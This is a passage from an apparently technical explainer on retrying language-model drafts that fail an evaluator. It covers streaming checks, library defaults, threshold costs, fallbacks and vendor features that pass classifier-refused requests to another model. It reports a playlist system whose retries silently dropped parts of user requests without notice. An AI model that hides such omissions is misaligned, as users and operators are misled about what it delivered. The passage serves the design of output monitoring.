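But even with a fast evaluator, users have to wait for the first word. Chatbots usually *stream* an answer, displaying it as the model writes. A system that might replace the draft has to hold it back, so in the example every user waits 3.9 seconds before seeing any text, including the 78% whose first draft passes.

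Some evaluators check the output as it streams. *ADTGuard* (2026) added 22 to 25 milliseconds to the wait for the first token and about 12% to the total time. The evaluators in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than the tested generators needed to write the next token. *SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence at a time, taking 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing for every check would add 0.58 seconds to a 16-sentence answer, but the added delay can be as low as 36 milliseconds if the generator writes the next sentence during each check.

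These evaluators can stop an answer, but they cannot remove text the user has already read. In the Halden draft, three sensible paragraphs would have appeared on the screen before the stock tip. An operator who wants a retry could instead hide the draft from the user while a streaming evaluator checks it, and abandon the draft at the first bad sentence. This would save time when the fault comes early, but it would have saved almost no time on the Halden draft.

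*Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports rare measurements from a deployed system with retries. The system builds playlists from written requests on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. If its search finds too few suitable songs, a language model diagnoses the problem and sends a suggestion back to the planning step. It has time for at most two retries.

The team tested Melo on 298 queries, chosen to include many difficult ones. Retries ran in 5.8% of sessions, and the median time for those sessions was 15.9 seconds longer than the 26.0-second median for the rest. Part of the gap may be because harder queries take longer anyway. Averaged over all sessions, the difference is about 0.9 seconds per session. Wang and colleagues report a larger effect, with the overall median rising from 28.4 to 32.5 seconds when they turned retries on. But a step that runs in so few sessions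 can hardly move the median by four seconds, so much of that rise probably comes from variation between runs.

### Default limits in software libraries

Two widely used libraries allow one retry by default, according to Guardrails AI's *Guards* and Pydantic's *Retries*. DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, lets the developer choose the number, and the examples in its *Output Refinement* mostly use three attempts. The standard output check in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has no retry.

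| Library | Retries by default | What happens when the last attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | One, when the library itself calls the model | It returns the result with a flag marking it as failed |
| Pydantic AI | One for the final answer | It raises an error |
| DSPy (BestOfN) | The developer chooses | It returns the highest-scoring attempt |
| NeMo Guardrails | None | It sends a fixed refusal |

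A limit of three allows three attempts in DSPy but four in Pydantic AI, which counts only the retries. Limits at different levels also multiply. In Pydantic's example, an agent with two output retries can make three requests for its final answer. If the OpenAI client also resends each request up to twice after a technical failure, the total can reach nine.

An application that uses Guardrails AI has to read the flag, or it may deliver an answer that failed the check. Pydantic AI keeps the retry messages in the conversation history, so the model receives its earlier failures again in later turns unless the developer removes them.

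These defaults are weak evidence that one retry is right for alignment failures, because the libraries often check the form of an output, such as whether a required field is present. A missing field is much easier to fix than imprudent advice.

### How the threshold sets the bill

The table shows how much compute a higher threshold takes when every false alarm leads to a retry. It uses invented catch and false-alarm rates for 1,000 drafts, 100 of them bad. The second row matches the evaluator from earlier examples, and an evaluation again takes 0.3 times as much compute as a generation.

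| Threshold | Bad drafts caught | Good drafts sent to retry | Average cost with one retry | Extra generations per additional bad draft caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 9 | 1.38 | – |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 1.46 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 180 | 1.65 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 405 | 1.95 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 catches 12 more bad drafts and sends 135 more good ones to the retry. Whether catching one more bad draft justifies 16 generations depends on the harm that draft would do. The operator also has to count the good drafts that the generator spoils when it retries them.

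A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many answers fail if many scores lie close to it. When Verma and colleagues tested RAIL Guard, 10.0% of answers scored below the threshold of 7.0, and the median score was 7.5. With a threshold of 7.5, about half of the answers would have failed. An update to the evaluator that lowered every score by half a point would have the same effect.

Their evaluator also reports its confidence in each score. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest confidence, 26.2% failed, compared with 0.56% in the quarter with the highest. The low-confidence quarter contained about two-thirds of all failures, so an operator could run a second, more expensive evaluation on only those answers.

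The threshold for triggering a retry can be higher than the threshold for delivering an answer. This gives mediocre drafts a chance to improve, and those that don't can still be delivered. The retry threshold then determines most of the extra computation, and the delivery threshold determines how many bad answers reach users.

### What to do after the second failure

If 78% of first drafts and 78% of retries pass, about 48 in 1,000 requests fail twice. If the requests include the hidden group of hard ones described at the start of this section, about 164 do. More attempts reduce the number of failures but may still leave many. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter programming model on a set of difficult problems. With one attempt per problem, the model failed to produce a program that passed the visible tests on 77.8% of the problems. With 50 attempts, it still failed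 on 38.9%.

| Fallback | Failures it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Serious harm, or a request with no acceptable answer | Ordinary users get nothing |
| Prepared redirect | Predictable topics with a good source of help, such as debt or illness | The message may not fit the question |
| Delivery with the low score recorded | Minor faults in tone, style or completeness | The user still receives the fault |
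| Human review | High stakes and time to wait | Staff costs and delay |
| Another model | A weakness of this generator | Another call, and possibly the same mistake |

A person can check a redirect in advance, so it cannot introduce a new false claim. SAFi's May rule uses a redirect after a second failure. Recording a low score helps the operator with later audits, but it helps the reader only if the system also attaches a warning to the answer.

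The time needed for human review depends heavily on the hard requests. At five minutes per case, reviewing 48 failures takes four hours and reviewing 164 takes nearly 14. Both failure counts come from 1,000 requests with the same average first-draft pass rate, so an operator who plans staffing from that average could have far too few reviewers.

Some systems choose a fallback partway through an answer. When every candidate for the next step fails, *LATTS* (2025), a method for step-by-step reasoning, can stop with a default reply such as "I don't know", continue with the highest-scoring failed step, go back one step, or start again. It also limits the number of fallbacks so that it can't keep going back or starting again forever.

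A technical failure needs different handling from a bad draft. The conversational assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) logs the reason for each fallback and separates faults such as timeouts from policy failures, because different people have to fix them. The message to the user should differ too. If the evaluator timed out, "please try again" is more honest than a refusal that implies the request was improper.

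### Automatic hand-over to another model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both documented automatic switching between models, triggered by their own safety systems rather than by an operator's alignment score. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers send high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that this may sometimes affect legitimate work.

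With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may run extra safety checks that delay the answer, and can offer the user a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user decides whether to accept, so this control does not switch models silently.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that sends a request to another Claude model when a safety classifier declines it. The feature covers requests to certain Claude models, and the developer has to turn it on. The developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one for that type of refusal. For some types, Anthropic recommends no other model, and the refusal stands. The response identifies the model that answered. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the feature and records which model produced each output, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Without that record,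 testers could attribute one model's answers to another.

Anthropic charges separately for the second model's answer. For about an hour after a hand-over, later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the second model, which avoids charges for attempts the classifier would probably decline again. An operator could similarly skip the retry in conversations where it has already failed several times.

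When the same request is sent to another model, that model gets no feedback on the failed output, so it just generates a new answer. The exception is when a streamed answer is blocked partway through and the second Claude model continues from the text already written. Operators who fail a draft with their own evaluator have to build their own hand-over, and they may want to choose the second model differently. A less capable model is a sensible choice for a dangerous request because it can do less damage. A stronger model, or one that makes different mistakes, is a better choice for a false claim about bond funds.

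### When a retry is better than refusing

The operator has to compare three outcomes: a good answer, a bad answer and a refusal. Let *L* be what the user loses if the system refuses instead of giving a good answer, and *H* how much worse a bad answer is than a refusal. Let *g* be the chance that the retry produces a good answer that passes, and *h* the chance that it produces a bad answer that passes. If *k* is the cost of the retry, including the delay, then retrying is better than refusing when

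g·L > h·H + k

Suppose every failed draft really is bad. The generator can repair three-quarters of them, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and can never repair the rest. The evaluator passes 95% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones, and the overhead of a retry equals 5% of *L*. The table shows what users who reach each retry receive, and how large *H* can be before the retry does more harm than good.

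| | Good answer delivered | Bad answer delivered | Worth trying if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retry | 57% | 8% | 6.5 × *L* |
| Second retry | 33% | 13% | 2.1 × *L* |
| Third retry | 12% | 17% | 0.4 × *L* |

For a clumsy but harmless explanation, *H* might equal *L*, so two retries would be worthwhile. For the false claim about bond funds, *H* might be four times *L*, which justifies one retry but not a second. For help with emptying a relative's bank account, *H* is so large that the system should refuse at once. A better evaluator would make retries worthwhile at much higher values of *H*. If it passed only 5% of bad revisions, the first retry would be worthwhile for *H* up to 26 times *L*, and the second for *H* up to about eight times *L*.

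In the same example, about nine in ten of the revisions that the evaluator rejects are actually bad. Delivering them makes sense only if a flawed answer is better than no answer.

A good fallback weakens the case for retrying. Suppose a prepared page gives the user half the benefit of a good answer. A retry can then add only the other half, and a bad answer also deprives the user of the page. For the bond-fund claim, this changes the first retry from a net gain of 0.20 × *L* to a net loss of about 0.13 × *L*, so the system should send the page instead of retrying.

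Measuring *g* and *h* separately is the hardest part in practice, because the system's own success rate combines them. Melo recorded a recovery in 59.1% of the sessions with a retry. When Wang and colleagues checked those recoveries by hand, 23% had dropped an important part of the request. One user asked for slow Mongolian-language rock from the 1960s with female singers, and the retry returned 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock with no notice that it had ignored the other conditions.

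If only the recoveries that kept the core of the request count as successes, *g* is about 46% and *h* about 14%. Ignoring the wait, Melo's retries are worthwhile unless a playlist that loses the core of the request is worse than an empty result by more than three times as much as a proper playlist is better than one. Wang and colleagues consider an imperfect playlist better than an empty one, so the decision to retry is easy for music. A finance assistant could do real harm if it dropped a user's condition without saying so, such as needing the money within a year, and the recorded 59.1% would overstate its chance of success by nearly a third.
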